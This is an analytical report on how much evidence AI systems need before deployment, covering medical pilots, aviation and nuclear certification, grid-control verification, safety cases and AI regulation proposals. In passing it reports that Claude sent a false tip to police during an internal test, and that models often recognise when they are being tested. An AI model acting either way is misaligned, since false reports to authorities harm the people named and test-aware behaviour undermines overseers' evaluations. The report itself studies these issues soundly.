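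Most of the safeguards in Utah's pilot are hard limits. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the system may renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes high-risk medicines, and a licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The system also checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons not to give the drug and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

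Some of these rules could be guaranteed absolutely. For example, a program could test all 18,336 possible pairs among 192 drugs against a list of dangerous interactions. The check would still miss interactions absent from the list and medicines that the patient forgets to mention. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the benefits against the limited information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions themselves. The comparison is fair, but access would make the interaction check much more useful.

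After five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would dispute about 65 of those recommendations. Some disputes may reflect ordinary differences in caution, so the dispute rate is not a rate of harm. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

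The results do not yet show what happens without doctors' review. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors still reviewed every renewal, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme, which they had learned about from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

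The pilot's plan requires doctors to review the first 250 patients. Even if none of those renewals were dangerous, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1.2 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include 1,200 dangerous ones. A clean record alone is therefore far too weak a basis for removing doctors. The hard limits make severe harm less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

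Delaying a prescription renewal can also harm patients, because someone who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets. Agreement between doctors and the AI does not measure that trade-off, but a trial could do so by randomly assigning patients to AI or ordinary renewal and comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions.

### Which patients a trial protects

Konrad and colleagues classify clinical trials and surveillance as probabilistic checks, and a good trial can provide a probabilistic guarantee. The Swedish researchers registered their trial and fixed the 20 per cent limit in the protocol, so outsiders can check the claim against a standard that the results did not influence. If AI had really raised the rate of interval cancers by 20 per cent, it would have passed a trial like this only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

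That guarantee covers women like those in the trial as a group, when radiologists use the same software in the same way. It does not cover every smaller group among them. For example, the researchers would expect fewer than two interval cancers among 1,000 women with a rare condition, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled their risk. The guarantee also does not cover women in a country with different scanners or screening intervals.

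Surveillance can extend the guarantee to later years and new versions. By the method used earlier for the hospital's alarm, a screening programme would need results from about 93,000 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers. It would also have to wait up to two years for those cancers to appear, and about 33 additional women would have an interval cancer before the alarm went off. A national programme could collect that many results quickly, but a single clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would need almost 19 years.

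Results for sepsis alerts differ so much across the four health systems that a hospital needs its own study before it can promise patients any particular sensitivity. A study's average result guarantees nothing for the patients it leaves out, who often include children and pregnant women. Hard limits on doses and a clinician who can overrule the software matter most for these patients.

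## Aviation, power, nuclear and other infrastructure

Airlines may not carry passengers in an aircraft that no regulator has certified, and nuclear operators must show regulators that their risks are under control. Hospitals, by contrast, often adopt medical AI on modest evidence. Aviation and nuclear power come closest to the proposed rule that deployment should depend on a guarantee. Both set numerical limits on failures, but the evidence that software meets those limits comes mostly from a disciplined process rather than a proof.

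### Setting a failure target

Regulators allow each fault that could destroy an airliner to occur at most about once per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 such faults, so they divided that rate by 100 to set the limit for each. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but it gave the designer of a single system a limit to work to.

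Engineers can meet such a limit for hardware through redundancy. If two flight computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Redundancy doesn't work for software errors, because two computers running the same program produce the same error on the same input. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because one software error shut down its navigation computer and the backup within a tenth of a second of each other.

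Chemical plants, railways and many other industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, or standards based on it. IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with one set of limits on dangerous failures for systems that work continuously and another for systems that act only in an emergency.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use | Failures per emergency |
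|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

An emergency system can be far easier to test than a controller that has to work every hour of the year. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the plant's owner will tolerate a burst tank once in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown system may then fail in at most one emergency in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. By the rule of three, 6,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure. If each takes ten minutes, the tests take about six weeks.

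For software, IEC 61508 mostly prescribes techniques for developers to use at each safety integrity level (SIL). It "highly recommends" formal proof only at SIL 4, and it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### How regulators certify flight software

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. They do not ask for a measured failure rate for the software.

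| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
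| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No code coverage required |

Developers at level A must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. They start from written requirements, such as "sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and either the wheels or the flaps are up". They break each down into more detailed requirements and then into code, and record which lines of code implement which requirement. If a line implements none, they must justify it or remove it.

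They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. The warning depends on three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. One test that triggers the warning could run every statement, which is enough for level C. For level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests here. These tests would reveal a missing check of the flaps.

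Formal proof is optional for aircraft software. Since 2011, the DO-333 supplement has let developers use formal methods in place of some tests, but most certified software flies without a complete proof. Aviation is therefore mainly a precedent for assurance rather than for proven guarantees. Engineers write down what the software should do, other people check each step, and the regulator can inspect the records. This process makes the target failure rate credible, but nobody has proved or directly measured that rate.

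The process also depends on correct requirements. The flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, largely did what its designers had specified. Their design allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the crashes as *system failures*, which often happen because components that meet their own requirements interact in ways nobody anticipated.

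### Why learned components do not fit

This process fails at the first step for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, because nobody can write requirements for individual pixels. Nor can anyone say which requirement a given weight in the network serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, identifies this as the gap in current certification. People design conventional software to be understood by other people, but training produces a detailed design that engineers can't trace directly to the functions they need.

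Code coverage also stops being useful. The code that runs a ReLU network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Processing a single image will usually execute every line and produce both outcomes of the test for negative numbers. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage without being able to find a runway.

Regulators therefore want evidence about the data and training as well as the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The agency expects developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and to test how the model responds to small disturbances and unusual cases.

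Such evidence is useful, but it is still evidence of performance. Suppose a developer divides runway images into 200 combinations of weather, light and runway type, and collects 10,000 test images, or 50 for each combination. Even if the network makes no errors, its error rate in any one combination could be as high as 6 per cent under the rule of three. To lower that limit to one in 1,000 for every combination, the developer would need 600,000 images.

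### European aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled further consultations on AI for the first and last quarters of 2026.

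Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers them for the first time, along with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. Near-term products are more modest. Ryan describes a cockpit assistant, a finalist in EASA's September competition for AI projects, that helps crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot.

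The proposed rules specify what developers must achieve in more detail than how to achieve it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an aircraft's operation into requirements for a network and its data. A detailed industry standard could help, and a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. Its draft of ARP6983/ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments in one ballot, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

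According to the committee's 2025 presentation, the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C, which excludes networks whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit for level C, one failure in 100,000 hours, is also about the lowest rate that a developer can establish before release by running 100 copies for a few months. The committee calls its approach performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An industry known for strict certification thus plans to admit these less critical learned components largely on measured performance.

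This cap is sensible for a camera system that nobody can specify. It seems too broad for small networks such as those in ACAS Xu, because a verifier can check some of their properties for every input in a stated range. The draft excludes such networks from levels A and B even if a developer has these proofs. A later edition could let proofs qualify a network for a higher level, at least when the proven properties fully cover the dangerous failure.

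### Nuclear plants and industrial control

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sets no requirements and is not formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself. An AI that helps design a safety system could do great harm, but engineers have time to check the design. They may not have time to check an AI's actions when it adjusts a reactor's controls, so either the AI has to work correctly or something more robust has to contain its mistakes.

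The three regulators write that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. This is a fair description of the very low failure rates that a reactor's safety functions need, but a large, representative test can give an upper bound for common failures in stable conditions. The regulators conclude that reliability may have to come from the design of the whole system, for example from conventional equipment that limits what the AI can output. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

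One of their examples shows why the quality of the AI still matters when the safety system is good. An AI analyses maintenance records for a turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which forces the reactor to shut down and puts more demand on its safety systems. The same thing could happen with the chemical tank. If an AI controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year instead of once every 10 years, then with the same shutdown system the tank will burst once in 2,000 years instead of once in 20,000.

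The regulators see uses where an imperfect AI would make people safer. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box might occasionally make a mistake, but it would spare workers a daily dose of radiation.

Water works, dams and factories rely on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine security agencies in the United States and allied countries. It notes that some controllers close to the machinery already run small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies or balance loads. Companies typically use language models further away, in business systems that may analyse data exported from the plant. An operator can enforce that separation with a data diode, an optical link with a transmitter on the plant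 side and only a receiver on the business side. A language model on the business side cannot send a command back through the diode, whatever it outputs.

CISA and the other agencies also warn that models can become less accurate as a plant changes, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. False alarms are another risk, because operators who get them often may ignore a real one. A model that checks 1,000 sensors every minute and wrongly raises an alarm in one check in 100,000 would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

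### A neural network for the power grid

Grid operators decide how much power each generator should produce by looking for the cheapest settings that meet demand without overloading a line, pushing a voltage out of range or exceeding what a generator can supply. This problem, called *optimal power flow*, is slow to solve for large grids because the equations for alternating current are nonlinear. A neural network trained on solved cases can assess thousands of situations in the time one conventional calculation takes, but its settings may violate one of these limits.

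Suppose a town needs d megawatts, somewhere between 60 and 100. A cheap generator can supply at most 80 and an expensive one supplies the rest. A trained network sets the cheap generator to

d − 1.2 × ReLU(d − 82).

Tests at demands of 60, 70, 80, 95 and 100 megawatts all give settings of 80 or less. A verifier instead treats the two sides of the ReLU separately. Up to a demand of 82, the setting equals demand. Above that, it is 98.4 − 0.2 × d, which falls as demand rises. The setting therefore peaks at 82, which is 2 megawatts over the generator's limit. The verifier also finds that this peak occurs at a demand of 82, which the five tests did not include.

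*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) applies the same idea to real networks by turning the whole network into an optimisation problem. An exact solution gives the largest amount by which the network can violate a generator or line limit, for any demand in a stated range. If the solver stops early, the true worst case may be larger than the one it has found.

Developers can also train a network to reduce this worst case. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) tested this on a simplified form of the problem for grids with 39, 118 and 162 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Training with a penalty for exceeding generator limits reduced the proved worst-case violation of those limits by at least 25 per cent. Penalties that rose more steeply with the size of the violation reduced it further, by at least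 20 per cent in every case.

The violations were smaller but not eliminated, and the bounds on cost were less reassuring for the largest grid. On the 39-bus grid, a squared penalty reduced the worst-case extra cost over the best settings from 10 to 6 per cent. On the 162-bus grid, a network trained in the same way could still choose settings that cost 45 per cent more than the best ones.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) moved to the full alternating-current problem and to grids with 57 to 793 buses. Similar networks in the 2026 verification competition had 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. During training, Giraud and colleagues calculate bounds on the worst violations so that the network learns to reduce them. One of their two designs predicts the voltage at every bus. The current in a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so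 a verifier checking that line can ignore the network's other outputs.

They report substantially smaller worst-case violations and the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size. "Verification" here means calculating a proven bound for every limit, so a verified network may still break one.

The design that is easier to verify also has a physical weakness, because its predicted voltages may correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 per cent across the whole grid, or 100 megawatts on a 10,000-megawatt grid. Errors at different buses can cancel out in that total, so the researchers also report the average error at each bus. A generator connected to the same bus can make up the difference, but at a bus with only customers, the mismatch could leave some without power or make the grid break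 a limit after all.

The proof also assumes a fixed set of lines, so it doesn't apply if the grid loses one. Grid operators normally plan for the sudden loss of any single line, which means 1,000 additional cases for a grid with 1,000 lines. For now, the neural network is most useful for suggesting settings. A conventional solver can use its answer as a starting point, or an operator can check the suggested settings against the grid equations before applying them. The worst-case bound shows how large a correction may be needed.

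### Letting better controllers in

Defenders of performance evidence can object that strict assurance keeps out systems that would save lives. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points to problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. If a network would prevent more crashes in fog than it caused, excluding it because nobody can trace its weights to requirements would lead to more deaths.

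The usual solution is to run the better-performing controller with a trusted fallback that can take over. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers have long used a similar approach for commercial software whose origins they could not check. EASA applies the same logic to AI tools used by aviation companies. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

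The fallback takes away part of the benefit. Suppose a chemical process works best at 395 degrees and becomes dangerous at 400. An old, imprecise controller stays at 380, while an AI controller could hold 395. If the backup cooling needs 8 degrees of margin, the monitor has to take over at 392. The AI can then use about 12 of the 15 degrees it would have gained, which is much better than banning the AI controller.

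This reply fails when the fallback cannot detect the danger. A thermometer measures temperature without machine learning, but no simple instrument can tell whether a shape in the fog is another aircraft on the runway. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for such systems often need AI to perceive their surroundings. They suggest using several different systems and limiting each to narrow conditions. Radio beacons on every airport vehicle would also help, but they would not reveal stray animals. The objection therefore still largely holds for perception, and regulators have to compare the AI's measured performance with that of pilots in the same fog.

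### How far the aviation analogy carries

Aviation is a good model for power stations, railways and chemical plants. Their engineers can list the dangerous events, measure most of the relevant quantities and specify a safe state, and their equipment changes slowly enough to allow a long review. An AI controller in these industries can fit into an existing safety system that has its own failure targets and trusted shutdown equipment.

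The analogy is weaker for a language model that answers questions for millions of people. An aircraft's designers can work through its functions and ask what happens if each fails, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions. Companies also replace language models every few months, while the committee on machine learning in aviation has spent seven years on a standard that still excludes reinforcement learning. Language models also have no agreed failure target. Regulators could derive one for aircraft because they had decades of accident records and a clear definition of a crash, but there is no comparable record of harmful legal advice and no agreement on what should count as harmful.

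Hazard analysis carries over from aviation to other fields better than failure rates do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied a safety engineering method to a system that monitors prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system. They found previously unrecognised hazards arising from how people and institutions use the systems. A hospital or police force could do the same analysis before buying such a system, even if nobody can estimate how often the system will fail.

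## How much assurance to require before deployment

Regulators already ask for very different amounts of evidence. Bank examiners read a bank's reviews of its own models, the FDA often clears medical software based on tests with stored data, and aviation authorities inspect how engineers wrote each program. A legislator writing a general rule for AI has to choose among requirements like these. The strictest isn't always the best, since a requirement that nobody can meet keeps out useful systems, but a requirement has to be strict enough to keep some systems out.

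### Six possible requirements

The table lists six requirements, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Requirement | Main cost | Who can check it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time | Anyone can read it, but few can confirm it | Publish vague or selective statements |
| Internal testing | Test cases with known answers | The company itself | Report only the tests that went well |
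| Outside testing | Fees, and access for the testers | The testers | Hire a lenient tester or supply a different model |
| Safety case | Months of work by engineers and reviewers | Experts in the field | Leave out awkward hazards |
| Quantitative risk bound | Thousands or millions of representative cases | Statisticians who have the data | Define harm narrowly or pick easy cases |
| Machine-checked proof | Writing the specification and modelling the world | Anyone with a trusted proof checker | Prove something easier than what matters |

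Stronger requirements don't always cost more to meet. Suppose a radiologist charges $20 to establish the right answer for one scan. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 scans without an error, or $60,000. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 costs $6 million. Verification software can prove in minutes, on one computer, that a small network never recommends a dose above a set limit. But that proof may cover only a small part of the harm people worry about, so a regulator should first name the harm and then ask which kind of evidence could address it.

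Some of the requirements also reinforce each other. If a company must register every test before running it and publish every result, it cannot hide its failures, so a little disclosure makes internal testing much harder to game.

### How a safety case works

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Many engineers add a list of doubts. The insulin pump's manufacturer might proceed as follows.

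1. *Claim.* State something that is either true or false: "When adults who are not pregnant wear the pump, it causes a dangerous low on at most one patient-day in 1,000."
2. *Argument.* Explain how the evidence would support the claim. The manufacturer argues that the pump can cause a dangerous low in only three ways: the network requests too much insulin, the sensor reads too high, or the patient's body responds unusually strongly. It allows each cause a third of the total, or one patient-day in 3,000.
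3. *Evidence.* Support each part. For the network, there is a proof that the monitor blocks any dose predicted to take glucose below 54. For the sensor and the body's response, there are 9,000 independent patient-days each without a dangerous low from that cause.
4. *Doubts.* List the reasons why the argument might fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. A reviewer might notice that nobody in the trial ran a long distance. The manufacturer must then collect more evidence, change the pump or narrow the claim to exclude days of hard exercise.

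This structure lets readers see where to object, but it can also make the total look more certain than it is. The two sets of patient-days each support a bound with 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both bounds hold may be only about 90 per cent. In a case that relies on 20 such bounds, the confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 36 per cent, even if the errors are independent.

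AI makes safety cases even harder to make. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification and known ways to fail, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many developers can argue only that a system is no worse than the existing one, which nobody certified. The owner of an application may also not control the model inside it. If a supplier updates the model in a hospital's application, the hospital's evidence no longer describes the system it uses. Lee and colleagues suggest software that links each claim to current monitoring results, an outside body to check the case, and a registry of approved versions. These measures would help to detect outdated evidence, but probably not hazards that nobody had listed.

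The best-known weakness of safety cases is that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod but missed the design flaw that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, even though the safety case was supposed to test that assumption.

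A regulator can reduce this bias by requiring a second team to write the case against deployment and paying that team for the faults it finds. The regulator should also ask which doubts remain, because if a safety case for a complicated system lists none, it probably had a poor reviewer.

### Two proposals for a minimum standard

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least". Tegmark compares this to the ban on selling drugs without figures for their side effects. Ideally, Tegmark argues, the bounds would be proofs that the laws of physics make a harm impossible, because a superintelligent adversary could find any gap that tests had missed.

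As evidence that this may be feasible, Tegmark describes a small experiment he ran with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. This demonstrates the method well, but addition already had an exact specification.

The comparison with drugs supports only the weaker form of the proposal, because a drug trial gives no more than an upper limit on the rate of side effects, based on a sample of patients. There is no similar sample of the people who will try to misuse a powerful model. The law would also have to set a maximum probability of catastrophe, because otherwise a developer could comply by stating, perhaps truthfully, that the probability is below 50 per cent. A limit low enough to reassure anyone would probably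 ban AGI until somebody found a new way to show that a system met it. People who think AGI could kill everyone may accept that, but a similar ban would be hard to justify for an ordinary medical device.

Konrad and colleagues would judge a use of AI by the arrangements around it, using a measure with six components called Verification Coverage. The table applies these components to a hospital's sepsis alarm.

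| Component | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the alarm's use falls within the approved use? |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check whether its warnings are right? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would the hospital notice if it got worse? |
| Accountability clarity | Which named person or body is responsible? |
| Contestability | Can patients get reasons and appeal? |
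| Revocation readiness | What result would lead to withdrawal, and who decides? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if it is not, and the lowest score is the system's result. A system with five ones and a zero averages 0.83, but its result is 0 and nobody may deploy it. A company therefore cannot make up for a missing appeals process with better benchmark scores. Even if all six components score 1, an institution still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may decline to approve the system.

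Konrad and colleagues graded the regulation of five fields and gave each at least one low grade: medicine and credit for monitoring, employment for withdrawal, autonomous systems for appeals, and criminal justice for four components. If a low grade counted as a zero, the rule would require deployers in all five fields to fill the gaps themselves or stop.

The rule seems wrong for driverless cars, because the lack of a right of appeal would outweigh any safety record, even though a pedestrian gains far more from an 80 per cent fall in injury crashes than from an appeal. It suits courts and lenders better, since a fair procedure is part of what they owe people. Konrad and colleagues apply it to "required" components, which leaves regulators some room to decide what each use needs. A score of 1 can also hide poor quality. For example, a hospital could document a withdrawal threshold so high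 that no plausible number of missed cases would reach it.

### Amodei's outline for frontier laboratories

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law for the companies that build the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

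Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises a proposal under which companies would assess each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. An agency could stop a release, or even a training run, if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

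Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The November outline focuses more on what happens before release. That is sensible, because thieves can steal a model before a company sells it, and Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police during an internal test. But as Parekh describes them, the principles require outside testing and adequate safeguards, not a numerical bound or a proof, which is much less than Tegmark wants.

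Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, less than a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, which is a good argument for a law that makes everyone wait.

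David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but businesses with many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

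How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so a high threshold would exempt most of them. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting these models would leave that concern unaddressed, but covering them all would make Sacks's objection much stronger. One solution, from Konrad and colleagues, is to place the duties on whoever puts a model to a consequential use. A start-up could then publish a small model freely, but a hospital that used it for diagnosis would need evidence for that use.

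*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is a reason to let someone else set the thresholds. Amodei's November outline gives that power to a public agency, whereas OpenAI's proposal from the same day, according to Parekh, names no enforcer.

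### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest existing AI law. It classes AI as high-risk in fields such as credit, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, document their work, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate and requires no proof.

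Under the text of the Act adopted in 2024, providers assess their own compliance in seven of the eight listed sensitive areas of use. In the eighth, biometrics, they need an outside body unless they have fully applied the official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body. The provider of a credit model therefore tests it internally and keeps paperwork that the authorities can inspect later.

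Self-assessment is fairly cheap. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. For a lender with 100,000 applications, the higher figure is about 40 cents per applicant, though the cost would be a greater burden for a start-up with one customer.

The standards for the EU's AI Act are late. A system that meets them counts as complying with the Act, so they are the easiest way for a company to know what the law requires. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for the eight listed areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those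 for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay is easy to defend, since companies would otherwise have had to assess themselves against requirements nobody had spelled out. But until the rules apply, people who are refused a job or a loan lack the protections the Act was meant to give them.

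California's law on frontier models, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that governments know too little to write detailed rules but that waiting could be dangerous, so the law makes companies produce the evidence that later rules will need. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

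A year on, Ziosi and colleagues call California's law a "critical first step" but find that the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, but neither company would obviously benefit from the stronger checks they recommend.

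A more basic weakness of SB 53 is that it mostly holds companies to their own promises, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties.

The United Kingdom has tried to build a market for outside checks on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, counted 524 companies in AI assurance, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of this market. A company has little reason to pay for an outside opinion that might delay its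 product unless a law, a customer or an insurer demands one.

### Who verifies and who pays

Mandatory outside testing requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year and one team needs 30 working days to review a model. Two teams could finish about half of the 30 reviews, and the remaining models would be released without a review.

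The framework assumed that private assessors would do much of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That seems right for frontier models, but government assessment would not work for the thousands of hospitals, lenders and employers that use AI, because no single agency could visit them all.

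Testers also need access. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators in, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have employee-like access. He adds that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. The leading laboratories signed the accord in September, but it is voluntary, according to VandeHei and Allen.

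An evaluator inside the company can read logs, talk to worried engineers and check whether the company follows its own procedures. This access matters more now that models often recognise tests, because evaluators may learn little from a score alone. But these evaluators need the company's permission to be there, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter and so can publish or report an unwelcome finding without risking their access. Evaluators also can't learn how a model performs in a particular hospital just by having access to the laboratory.

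Payment can distort audit results even when auditors have good access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system for two years. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Regulators of AI could copy this by charging developers a fee and choosing the testers themselves, so that developers could not pick testers who were likely to give them a favourable report.

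### Liability and insurance

The law could let companies deploy AI systems without prior approval and make them pay for any harm the systems cause. A company usually knows more about its system than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Companies also wouldn't have to wait for permission.

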